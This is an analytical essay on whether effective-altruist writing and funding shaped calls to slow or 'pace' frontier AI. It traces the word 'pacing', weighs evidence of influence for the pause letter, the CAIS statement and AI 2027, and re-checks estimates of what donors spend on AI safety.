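The rule is about relative speed, as the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows. Safety advances at a fixed rate between 0 and 1, where 1 is the top speed of AI development, and the danger depends on how far capabilities are ahead of safety. If safety advances at 0.4 a year and capabilities at 1, the gap grows by 0.6 a year and reaches 3 after five years. In this example, either holding capabilities to 0.4 or raising the speed of safety work to 1, with no restriction on capabilities, would stop the gap from growing. The model also gives a reason for pessimism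 about leaving the matter to the companies. Even when safety advances at nearly top speed, there is still an equilibrium in which all the companies race, because none gains by slowing down alone.

Effective altruists took up Bostrom's rule openly. Toby Ord, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, presented it in *The Precipice* (2020), but emphasised speeding up protective technologies because stopping a risky one may be too difficult. This matters for the charge against EA, since a movement that wanted only to restrict technology would have had little use for Ord's version.

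In the debate of 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a similar rule that would set thresholds for risky kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff into new applications, or into making further automation safer. The proposal resembles Bostrom's in structure, but moving resources from dangerous to safer work is an obvious enough idea that the resemblance is only weak evidence that IFP's proposal derives from his.

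This argument, too, came from circles that later overlapped with EA. Bostrom published it seven years before EA began, when he was a leading figure in transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to enhance humans. Critics would be right to say that effective altruists did much to keep it in circulation.

### The word "pacing"

In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that Jasmine Wang "coined the term 'pacing'" after returning to OpenAI in 2025, and that the July letter popularised it.

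The evidence that Wang coined "pacing" is testimony from people with an interest in presenting their careers well. But they were in a good position to know, and they were writing to people at OpenAI who could have contradicted them. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), but that dispute has little bearing on who coined the word. A dated memo or message showing that Wang used it before her colleagues did would make the claim much stronger.

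The word has an earlier history in debates about technology. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collected papers on "the pacing problem", the tendency of law and ethics to fall behind technology. It grew out of a "Pacing Project" at Arizona State University. Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale, used the word the same way in The Bridge (2018): "There has always been a pacing problem." In this usage the law has to speed up, whereas in the July letter AI development may have to slow down.

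The two senses were never completely separate. One chapter in the volume by Marchant and colleagues is titled "Pacing Science and Technology with Codes of Conduct", which makes technology the thing to be paced. *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration*, an April 2025 document from Future of Being Human, also at Arizona State, is closer still to Wang's usage. It observes that frontier labs "diverge widely on openness, pacing, and responsibility". Wang may or may not have been using the word by then. But "pace" is ordinary English, and two people could easily choose it independently, so the earlier use is poor evidence that Wang borrowed it. The most defensible version of the three researchers' claim is that Wang turned an existing word into the name of a policy option.

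The companies were discussing the policy before its name caught on. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", in a post quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The next week Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international body that could slow development so that safety and alignment "can keep pace", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Altman and Pachocki used the older language of safety keeping up to justify slowing AI down.

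The July letter used "pace" as a verb with the frontier as its object. Signing it is evidence that someone accepted the word, not that they had used it before, and the signatories wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who signs as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi considers distinguishing pacing from older terms such as "pause" or "shutdown" one of the letter's cleverest moves, because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. Nate Soares, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, called "pace" a "weasel-word" for much the same reason.

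In *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, Fist and Khan ask what pacing means before they ask whether governments should do it. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that nobody can turn off. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, defines pacing in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. By that definition, a long ban could count as pacing, which most people who signed the letter probably did not intend.

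The word is easy to trace from the letter to Amodei. He signed the letter, and when he introduced his plan to pace the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he linked the phrase to the letter's website. He defined pacing as building AI at a balanced rate, with time for companies to make their models safe and for outside evaluators to check them, and said that it did not mean halting training. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he had made pacing one of five principles for legislation, but he still rejected a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

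On the available evidence, company staff gave the word its current meaning, probably beginning with Wang. Some of them may have ties to EA, but the word's history can be explained without assuming that the movement was involved.

Amodei traces the idea of pausing or slowing AI "as far back as 2023", and links to an open letter of that March calling for a six-month pause. This again stops at a famous source. In December 2022 Katja Grace, a researcher with long-standing ties to both the rationalist community and EA, had published "Let's think about slowing down AI", which complained that people worried about AI risk had hardly considered the option. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy has funded, proposed that all frontier developers pause certain work if tests revealed sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Before the July letter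 appeared, Joe Carlsmith had also analysed the option on the EA Forum, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, under the name "capability restraint". He works at Anthropic and used to work at Open Philanthropy, so he belongs in both the company and the EA columns. People with EA ties worked out some of the first detailed proposals for holding back frontier AI, though they did not invent the idea of holding back a dangerous technology. Grace's complaint suggests that, as late as 2022, the movement had not been campaigning to slow AI.

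## How to show that an essay reached public debate

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, appeared three months after Katja Grace's essay on slowing down AI. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The timing alone doesn't show that the essay led to the letter, because two texts can resemble each other when their writers have read the same third text or were alarmed by the same events. Anyone who claims that an argument passed from one source to another has to address these alternatives.

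### What has to be shown

Five kinds of evidence matter:

- Access: the later author had the earlier text, or a summary of it, within reach.
- Order: the earlier text really is earlier, counting drafts and conversations.
- Distinctive features: both texts contain the same odd phrase, unusual example or mistake.
- Acknowledgement: the later author names the source.
- No better explanation: a shared source, a shared event or common knowledge would not account for the match.

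To have influenced someone, an essay must have been available to them and must have appeared before they took up its ideas. These are hoop tests, meaning that failing one rules out influence but passing both doesn't prove it, and almost any essay on the open web passes the first. Among distinctive features, shared mistakes are the best evidence, because two people are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Mapmakers used to draw fake streets so that they could recognise copies. Acknowledgement is strong evidence that someone knew a text, but it doesn't show that the text changed their mind, since politicians also cite texts to support opinions they already held.

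It also matters which part of an essay reached public debate. A politician may pick up its topic, wording, reasoning or recommendation, and can easily take one without the others. The charge against effective altruists, that they got people to want AI slowed down, is mainly about the recommendation.

### Four tools and their limits

Tracing citations is the easiest method. The pause letter's first footnote cites twelve works to support the claim that AI can pose "profound risks". They include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a report on power-seeking AI that Joe Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy. They also include "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who publicly objected to the letter within days. A citation shows that the people who wrote the letter knew of a work and thought it useful to mention, but not that they got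 the idea from it.

Programs that detect text reuse cut each document into overlapping runs of words and count the runs that two documents share. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single sentence saying that the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence has 22 words and therefore 18 runs of five. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, later quoted it exactly, so all 18 match. When Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported it for the *New York Times*, the paper printed "A.I." with full stops. A simple program treats that as a different word, which spoils five of the runs and leaves 13. The usual measure of similarity divides the shared runs by all the different runs in the two texts:

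13 ÷ (18 + 18 − 13) ≈ 0.57

The program would score an exact quotation as just over half identical unless someone had set it to ignore the full stops. The full stops could also be useful evidence, because a later writer who kept them would probably have copied the sentence from the *Times* or from another paper with the same house style. Checking for text reuse doesn't detect paraphrase, however, so a speech by a senator who had read Grace's essay and put its reasoning in his own words would score zero.

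Phrase tracking can show how a quotation spread through the whole news cycle. Jure Leskovec, Lars Backstrom and Jon Kleinberg published the best-known version in 2009. Their program linked each quotation to longer ones with nearly the same wording, then cut the weaker links until each cluster of variants led back to one full version. It could then plot how often news sites and blogs used any variant in a cluster each hour. According to the project's site, MemeTracker, the program tracked more than 17 million phrases, with 54% of the mentions on blogs and 46% in news media. In a summary for the Berkman Klein Center (2010), Leskovec reported that attention to a phrase typically peaked in the news 2.5 hours before it peaked on blogs.

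That lag counts against the assumption that ideas start on blogs and move to newspapers, but only for quotations that spread within days. An argument that took three years to get from LessWrong to a senator, and was reworded along the way, would not appear in such data. The method would work well on the CAIS sentence but badly on "slow down AI", which anybody might say. It also shows when attention rose but not why, and a hundred sites that reprint one agency story look like a hundred separate decisions to cover it.

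Interviews can fill the gaps, since people often know where they got an idea but never wrote it down. But they also forget, and they like to think they were influential. An interviewer who asks "What made you change your mind?" before mentioning any particular essay will get a more reliable answer than one who asks whether the essay was important.

### *Superintelligence* and its famous readers

Bostrom's book came out in Britain in July 2014. It is closely tied to EA, since Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Toby Ord also worked and which later received money from Open Philanthropy. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August. Early in 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that it was the best thing he had seen on the topic.

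Both men clearly knew the book and thought highly of it. But in June 2014, before it was published, Musk had told CNBC that he invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on a technology that might be dangerous. Unless he had seen a draft, he did not get the worry from Bostrom, though he may have got better arguments for it. He and Altman helped to found OpenAI in December 2015, so if the book moved them to act, it led them to build AI rather than try to restrict it.

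The best-documented route from *Superintelligence* to elected officials is through the pause letter, which cites the book in a footnote and which some members of the European Parliament answered. The footnote is the weakest step, because it lists twelve titles and the letter would have read much the same without Bostrom's.

### Grace's essay and the pause letter

Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project housed at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she recalls looking for the most important thing to work on more than ten years earlier. She was interested in aid to poor countries, but people worried about AI told her to think about AI instead.

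Grace's argument certainly reached one journalist. Her 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, is subtitled "Averting doom by not building the doom machine". On 20 March 2023, Vox published Sigal Samuel's *The case for slowing down AI* (2023), which suggests that "We could just ... not build the doom machine." Samuel names Grace, quotes several passages of her reasoning about an arms race with China, and had interviewed her. Given the order of dates, the unusual phrase and the acknowledgement, there is no reason to look for another explanation. Samuel also quotes Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who wanted to halt work on more powerful AI for five to ten years at a time. Arguments from people with EA ties were therefore in the general press two days before the date on the pause letter. However, Samuel writes for Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism, so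 the arguments had not spread far beyond EA circles.

The link from Grace to the letter is much weaker. Her essay came first, so the people who wrote the letter could have read it, but the letter doesn't cite it or use the phrase "doom machine". According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as the heads of several AI nonprofits, and the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. Grace signed it. On the podcast, the host remarked that her essay had "preempted" the letter, but she spoke as someone who had weighed whether to support it and claimed no part in it.

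Some of the examples do match. Grace mentions human cloning and genetic modification as technologies that countries have held back from, and the letter lists both. Grace and the FLI staff also point to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to experiments with recombinant DNA. However, these are common examples, and FLI had its own reason to think of Asilomar. It held an AI conference there in 2017, and the letter cites the resulting principles.

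The letter suggests a different source for the proposal. It quotes a recent statement by OpenAI that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use, and responds, "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the date on the letter, and that release explains the timing better than a three-month-old essay does. One of the signatories, the writer Erik Hoel, had also published a call for a "Butlerian jihad" against AI in June 2021, well before Grace's essay. No document connects her essay to the letter. Somebody at the institute may well have read it, since few people work in this field, and a draft or an email could still show that it influenced the letter.

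The institute has its own tie to EA through its co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The letter's signatories are more mixed and include Musk, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023 and more than 30,000 after a year. Pranksters added false names in the first days.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was among the first official bodies to respond to the letter. Fox News reported that, about a week after the letter's date, UNESCO called on countries to implement its recommendation on the ethics of AI immediately. The Future of Life Institute counts this as an effect of the letter, and in a sense it was. But UNESCO was using the occasion to promote a text that its members had endorsed in November 2021 and that it thought provided all the necessary safeguards. It did not take up the letter's call for a pause.

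Twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act did much the same in April, in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They disagreed with the letter's "more alarmist statements" but shared its "core message", which they described as the need for "significant political attention". This understates the letter, which demanded a moratorium. They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that others build on, and asked for a global summit. This is good evidence that the letter reached lawmakers, since they name it and answer it, but poor evidence that it changed the law, because the parliament was already working on the Act and the members say the public release of powerful AI had made them reconsider.

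Max Tegmark, the institute's president, credits the letter with much influence. In an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, he said he had never expected an immediate pause and wanted to make people feel safe discussing one. He also mentioned the Senate hearings that followed. He knew his own aim, but he was not well placed to know why the Senate acted. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), writing for the institute in *The Pause Letter*, conceded that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up. Aguirre also listed President Biden's executive order, the first AI safety summit and the passage of the AI Act. All three followed the release of ChatGPT as well as the letter, so their timing alone doesn't show that the letter caused them.

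### One sentence from the Center for AI Safety

The CAIS statement is the easiest of these texts to trace because people quoted it whole. Open Philanthropy had funded the centre. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, credits 80,000 Hours with steering him towards AI safety but denies being an advocate for EA. More than 350 people signed the statement, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. According to the forum announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, the centre hoped to bring extinction risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people treat as respectable.

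The sentence did well by that standard. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023) on 13 September and credited it to hundreds of AI developers, academics and experts. Sunak quoted it on 26 October, in the UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). Both used its exact words and named their source, so the wording clearly passed from the centre to the two leaders.

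The dates give less support to the idea that the statement persuaded Sunak. On 24 May, six days before it appeared, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Industry Slice's *UK government acknowledges 'existential' risk of AI* describes this as the British government's first acknowledgement of an "existential" risk. The three men then signed the statement. Sunak's concern and the statement therefore share a source, and the statement could have reflected the company chiefs' views without influencing his. Soon after it appeared, he said he was "looking very carefully" at the risk of extinction, as STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported. Given the meeting, he would probably have said something similar without the statement if a journalist had asked him.

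Sunak's policy also changed less than his language. On 31 May, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) described the government as "keenly light touch". In his October speech, Sunak placed the loss of control over AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases" and said Britain would not rush to regulate. He hosted the first international AI safety summit a week later, but the European lawmakers had been asking for such a meeting since April. The evidence is weakest for the step from quoting the sentence to restricting anything, because the sentence doesn't call for any particular policy.

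Public opinion is also hard to credit to the statement, because the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* cites an earlier poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future.

### "AI 2027" and the vice president

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates its own research and, in one ending, kills everyone. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and had once worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that grew out of EA. Another author, the blogger Scott Alexander, has long defended EA in public.

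Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, said that more than a million people read the scenario in its first few weeks. In 2026, Rodriguez and Cox wrote of "millions". These figures come from supporters, since 80,000 Hours also made a video summarising the scenario and encouraged people to watch it. The video is a documented case of an EA organisation spreading an argument under its own name.

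The scenario also reached a more highly placed reader than any of the other texts, Vice President JD Vance. On 15 May the *New York Times* published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a podcast conversation with Kokotajlo. Vance appeared on the same podcast days later and told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", adding that he had not listened to the episode. He volunteered this and had little to gain from it, and his source was the scenario itself rather than the interview.

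Knowing that Vance read AI 2027 does not establish what he took from it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause, Vance wondered whether China would pause too. People who share the fears behind the scenario have disagreed about this answer ever since. Some were delighted that a vice president would treat a pause as conceivable, and others thought that the scenario had failed because he had come away thinking about the race. The text allows for both readings, since its characters race because a Chinese rival is close behind, but it was presented as a forecast and not as a recommendation. Nobody has shown that AI 2027 changed American policy, and Trump's remarks about a hoax in September 2026 suggest that it did not.

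The same group later stated its recommendation openly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040, and Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway self-improvement. The AI employees' letter on pacing followed 19 days later. This timing is consistent with the group having influenced the letter but doesn't establish it, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly discussed slowing down in June, and the word "pacing" came from inside the companies.

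### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, published in September 2025, argues that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone and that countries should agree to ban it. Both authors work at MIRI, which is older than EA but has received grants from Open Philanthropy. Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that when he was giving out AI safety grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it over its rivals, and it answered "moral clarity".

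Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, were mixed. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, a critic in the *New York Times* compared it to a Scientology manual, while the *New Yorker* listed it among the best books of the year. Its publicity includes praise from Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Suzanne Spaulding, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security. Spaulding wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares raise a serious issue that "demands" attention. Like the European lawmakers in 2023, she supported giving the issue attention without committing herself to the ban.

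The book also reached Congress, where Representative Brad Sherman of California held it up at a hearing, recommended it and complained that the AI companies were not really focused on the problem. This looks like strong evidence that Yudkowsky had won over a lawmaker.

But Sherman had given a speech about the same danger in 2007, two years before Giving What We Can existed. He called engineered intelligence more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons, and he described a feedback loop in which computers help create still more intelligent computers. People who had worked on AI risk for years were surprised to learn of the speech and regretted that nobody had contacted him sooner, though several organisations have contacted his office more recently. The book gave Sherman something to hold up, but an investigator who started from the hearing would have wrongly credited the book with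 a conviction he had expressed 18 years earlier.

### What news coverage can add

Famous readers don't represent the public, so to find out whether an argument spread more widely, researchers use content analysis, which means sorting a large sample of articles into fixed categories and counting them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) uses risk categories from a taxonomy developed at MIT and reports what share of each country's articles on AI mentioned each category. Chi-square tests, which check whether differences are larger than chance would produce, showed significant differences between countries for every category except privacy and security.

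This is weak evidence against the idea that a handful of English-language texts set the agenda everywhere. Editors in all these countries could read the same open letters, yet they stressed different dangers. But the paper compares countries rather than periods, so it can't show whether extinction became a more common subject after the pause letter or the CAIS statement. It also appeared in July 2025, before Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the events of 2026.

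The number of articles that mention a particular AI risk can rise simply because newspapers are writing more about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), another study of AI in the news, notes that several earlier studies found a sharp increase in coverage of AI in general. Suppose a group of newspapers ran 1,000 articles a month about AI in 2022, of which 20 mentioned extinction, and 4,000 a month in 2026, of which 60 did (the figures are invented). A campaigner could truthfully say that coverage of extinction had tripled, even though its share of AI coverage had fallen from 2% to 1.5%.

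A study that could test the charge against EA would track the weekly share of AI articles that mention extinction in the same newspapers, starting in early 2022. It would mark the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 as well as the letters, because a letter dated March 2023 could not have caused a rise that began in December 2022. It would also record whom each article credits with the warning. If most articles named Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI researcher who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, or the heads of the AI companies, the next step would be to find out where their worries came from.

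## How to read the funding figures

Critics' estimates of what effective altruists spend on AI risk range from half a billion dollars to $43 billion. The totals differ mainly because the critics count different things. Some count only grants for work on AI, while others include grants for malaria nets and fortunes that company founders have promised to give away. Anyone using a total needs to check the original source for whose money it covers, whether the donor has already given it, and what it was for.

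### Weiss-Blatt's totals

Nirit Weiss-Blatt published the half-billion figure in December 2023 in Techdirt's *2023*. She added up grants made since 2014, mainly by Open Philanthropy but also by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, FTX's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals. She left out grants for work on more immediate problems such as bias and job losses.

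Weiss-Blatt's total is well supported. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, puts Open Philanthropy's grants to the field at $330 million by 2023, about two-thirds of her figure. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, while Weiss-Blatt is a fierce critic of the field, so they had no shared interest in agreeing. But both relied on Open Philanthropy's own records, so any mistake there would affect both figures.

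Weiss-Blatt later wrote in a post that two summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and that the true figures were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The post survives in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that by November 2025 Weiss-Blatt was saying donors had put in more than $1 billion.

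This addition combines $500 million that funders gave away with $665 million that one organisation received, nearly all of the latter in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. An organisation can hold such a gift for years, and if it passes some of it on, a list that includes both the gift and the later grants counts the same dollars twice. The $665 million is also hard to reconcile with Weiss-Blatt's earlier statement that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of FLI's funds. If Buterin's gift made up the other tenth, Musk would have had to give about $6 billion, so the 90% must describe a particular period or leave out Buterin's gift.

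In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt mapped $2.879 billion in funding. About $2.034 billion of it, or 71%, came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). She left out another $868.4 million as uncertain, and including it would have raised the total by 30%.

Coefficient's part can be checked. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gives $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and over $1 billion "on track" for 2026. Adding the $330 million for earlier years gives, in millions:

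330 + 168 + 351 + 1,000 = 1,849

That is within 10% of Weiss-Blatt's figure. Grants for AI policy may explain some of the gap, because Coefficient's yearly figures cover only technical safety, security and field-building (training and recruiting people). Coefficient's public list of grants shows about $400 million for AI safety in 2025, also a little more than the $351 million.

Weiss-Blatt's estimate for Coefficient is about right, but more than half of the money in this reconstruction dates from 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, after the AI employees had published their letter on pacing. The half-billion total is the better figure for explaining the open letters of 2023, because most of the grants in the larger sum came later.

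### The $43 billion

The largest figure comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, which the Bull Moose Project, a populist-right group, published in late April 2026, according to its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026). The figure combines $5.9 billion that donors have "deployed" with $37.8 billion that they have pledged.

The $37.8 billion had appeared about a month earlier in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* as a rough estimate of what Anthropic's seven co-founders might give. All seven have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer, an online publication about AI, assumed that each owned 1.8% of the company and that it would go public at its February valuation of $380 billion:

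$380 billion × 0.018 × 0.8 ≈ $5.47 billion each

Transformer gave this as roughly $5.4 billion and multiplied by seven to get $37.8 billion. Without the rounding, the result is $38.3 billion. The Bull Moose Project has the same rounded number, so it very probably took the figure from Transformer or from a source that both used.

Transformer said this money might never materialise, since the valuation could fall and the founders could break their word. The pledge also doesn't commit the money to AI, and Transformer expected that much of it might go to charities such as those GiveWell recommends. Anthropic has since gone public, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company itself has pledged another 5% of its shares. The promised sum therefore now changes with the share price. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*,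 Buzzetti nevertheless describes the founders' pledge as money for "their fight to manipulate American public opinion".

The other $5.9 billion includes $3.9 billion in grants by Coefficient for all causes. Its grants for AI up to the end of 2025 come to about $0.85 billion (330 + 168 + 351 million), plus whatever it spent on AI policy in 2024 and 2025. Removing one item at a time gives:

| Step | Amount removed | Amount left |
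|---|---|---|
| Headline total | | $43.7 billion |
| Take out pledges that nobody has paid | $37.8 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Set aside money that isn't Coefficient's | $2.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Take out Coefficient's grants for other causes | about $3.05 billion | about $0.85 billion |

The remainder is about 2% of the headline figure. The $2.0 billion in the third row is harder to classify because it covers donors as different as Sam Bankman-Fried and Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and early backer of OpenAI, and may include gifts to politicians. Even if all of it had gone to AI safety, the total would be less than 7% of the headline figure.

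Transfers between organisations can also inflate a funding total. The Bull Moose Project names the Tides Foundation among the bodies that pass money on. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to such a body, which keeps $1 million for its costs and grants $9 million to five campaign groups. A list of every grant would add up to $19 million, though only $10 million left the donor. An investigator can avoid this by counting money either when it leaves the original donor or when it reaches the group that spends it, but not both.

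The political figures are even less reliable. The Bull Moose Project's summary says that 99.8% of $611 million in political giving by the whole network went to Democrats. Buzzetti applies the same 99.8% to a much smaller group, Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The *New York Post*, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, says the $611 million also went to "dark money groups" and AI safety organisations. These three claims differ, and a reader can't tell which one the percentage belongs to.

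Buzzetti is also wrong to say that the groups spent the whole $6 billion in support of Democrats and left-wing causes. Coefficient Giving says its largest grant ever, made jointly with GiveWell, is $276 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Even InfluenceWatch, a site run by a conservative research group, describes the recipients of Open Philanthropy's grants as mostly non-partisan.

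### What the money pays for

A funding total for AI safety still includes work that has little to do with a campaign to restrict AI. According to Campos and Schiff, Open Philanthropy's grants trained young researchers, paid for conferences and fellowships, and supported academics and new organisations. They say the field worked mostly on technical research until 2023, then moved a large share of its effort to policy.

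Coefficient names four of its large recent grants or renewals, which give a rough idea of its priorities:

| Purpose | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research ($160 million); Redwood Research (over $70 million) | $230 million | 75% |
| Data and policy-relevant research | Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | $68 million | 22% |
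| Field-building | An institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety | $10 million | 3% |
| Public advocacy | None | $0 | 0% |

These shares aren't a reliable guide to the whole portfolio, because Coefficient chose the examples and its post deals mainly with technical work, though it has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Redwood's money is for two years and Epoch's for three, so neither sum is a yearly budget. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a $36 million grant to Redwood, which is about one year's worth of the larger figure. An investigator who added the two without checking the dates could easily count a year twice.

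Public advocacy is a small and recent part of the spending. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions, and that paying for social media videos is a change of strategy. ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the danger of superintelligence, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that got 1.8 million views. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, October 2026) describes a Silicon Valley nonprofit, close to the AI safety movement, that is paying for coverage of AI. The $10 million is about 1% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI this year.

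Publicity's small share of the funding is good evidence against the claim that donors spent most of their money on frightening the public. It doesn't show that the publicity had little effect, because publicity is cheap and one video can reach more people than a hundred technical papers.

Funders also differ in what they want. Jaan Tallinn openly lists speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities for the money he gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund gave about $35 million in 2025, roughly a tenth of what Coefficient committed to AI. The case that EA money promotes restriction is stronger for Tallinn's fund than for Coefficient, although Coefficient accounts for most of the money in the totals.

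### Bed nets and elections

Older figures support Zachary Robinson's claim that global health long received much more money than AI. According to a LessWrong count quoted in the machine-made Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy had spent $336 million of $2.8 billion (about 12%) on AI safety.

That no longer describes Coefficient well. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that it was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and Coefficient expects over half of that to go to AI. GiveWell's grants came to $418 million in 2025, and its 2026 grants had passed $400 million by the middle of the year, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Some of GiveWell's grant money comes from Coefficient, so adding the two organisations' totals would count that money twice.

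The comparison also depends on whether one counts commitments or grants. Coefficient committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and on 30 November it raised its commitment for 2026 to 2028 to $4.5 billion. But Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, also says that the GiveWell-recommended grants it had funded so far in 2026 came to $373.4 million. The $1 billion for AI looks nearly three times as large as that sum, but it is a commitment, so the fair comparison is with the 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations, which is about equal.

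Spending on elections is much smaller than either, but it aims directly at lawmakers. The largest known sums are:

| Group | Aim | Amount | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | A single national framework for AI rules | $125 million | Raised in 2025 |
| Innovation Council | Industry-friendly policy, aligned with Trump | $100 million | Planned |
| Build American AI | Advertising for the same agenda as Leading the Future | $10 million | One campaign |
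| Public First | Support for candidates who want AI safeguards | $50 million | Fundraising target |

These figures come from Pixel Envy, except the Innovation Council's, which comes from Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $12.5 million each (Sludge, 2026). On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action. That gift counts towards Public First's target, so adding the two would count it twice. Whether it is EA money depends on how one classifies Anthropic, but either way it is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future raised.

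CNBC found that both networks accept some regulation and differ mainly over whether federal law should override state law. Their funding totals therefore don't measure how much money supports or opposes restricting AI.

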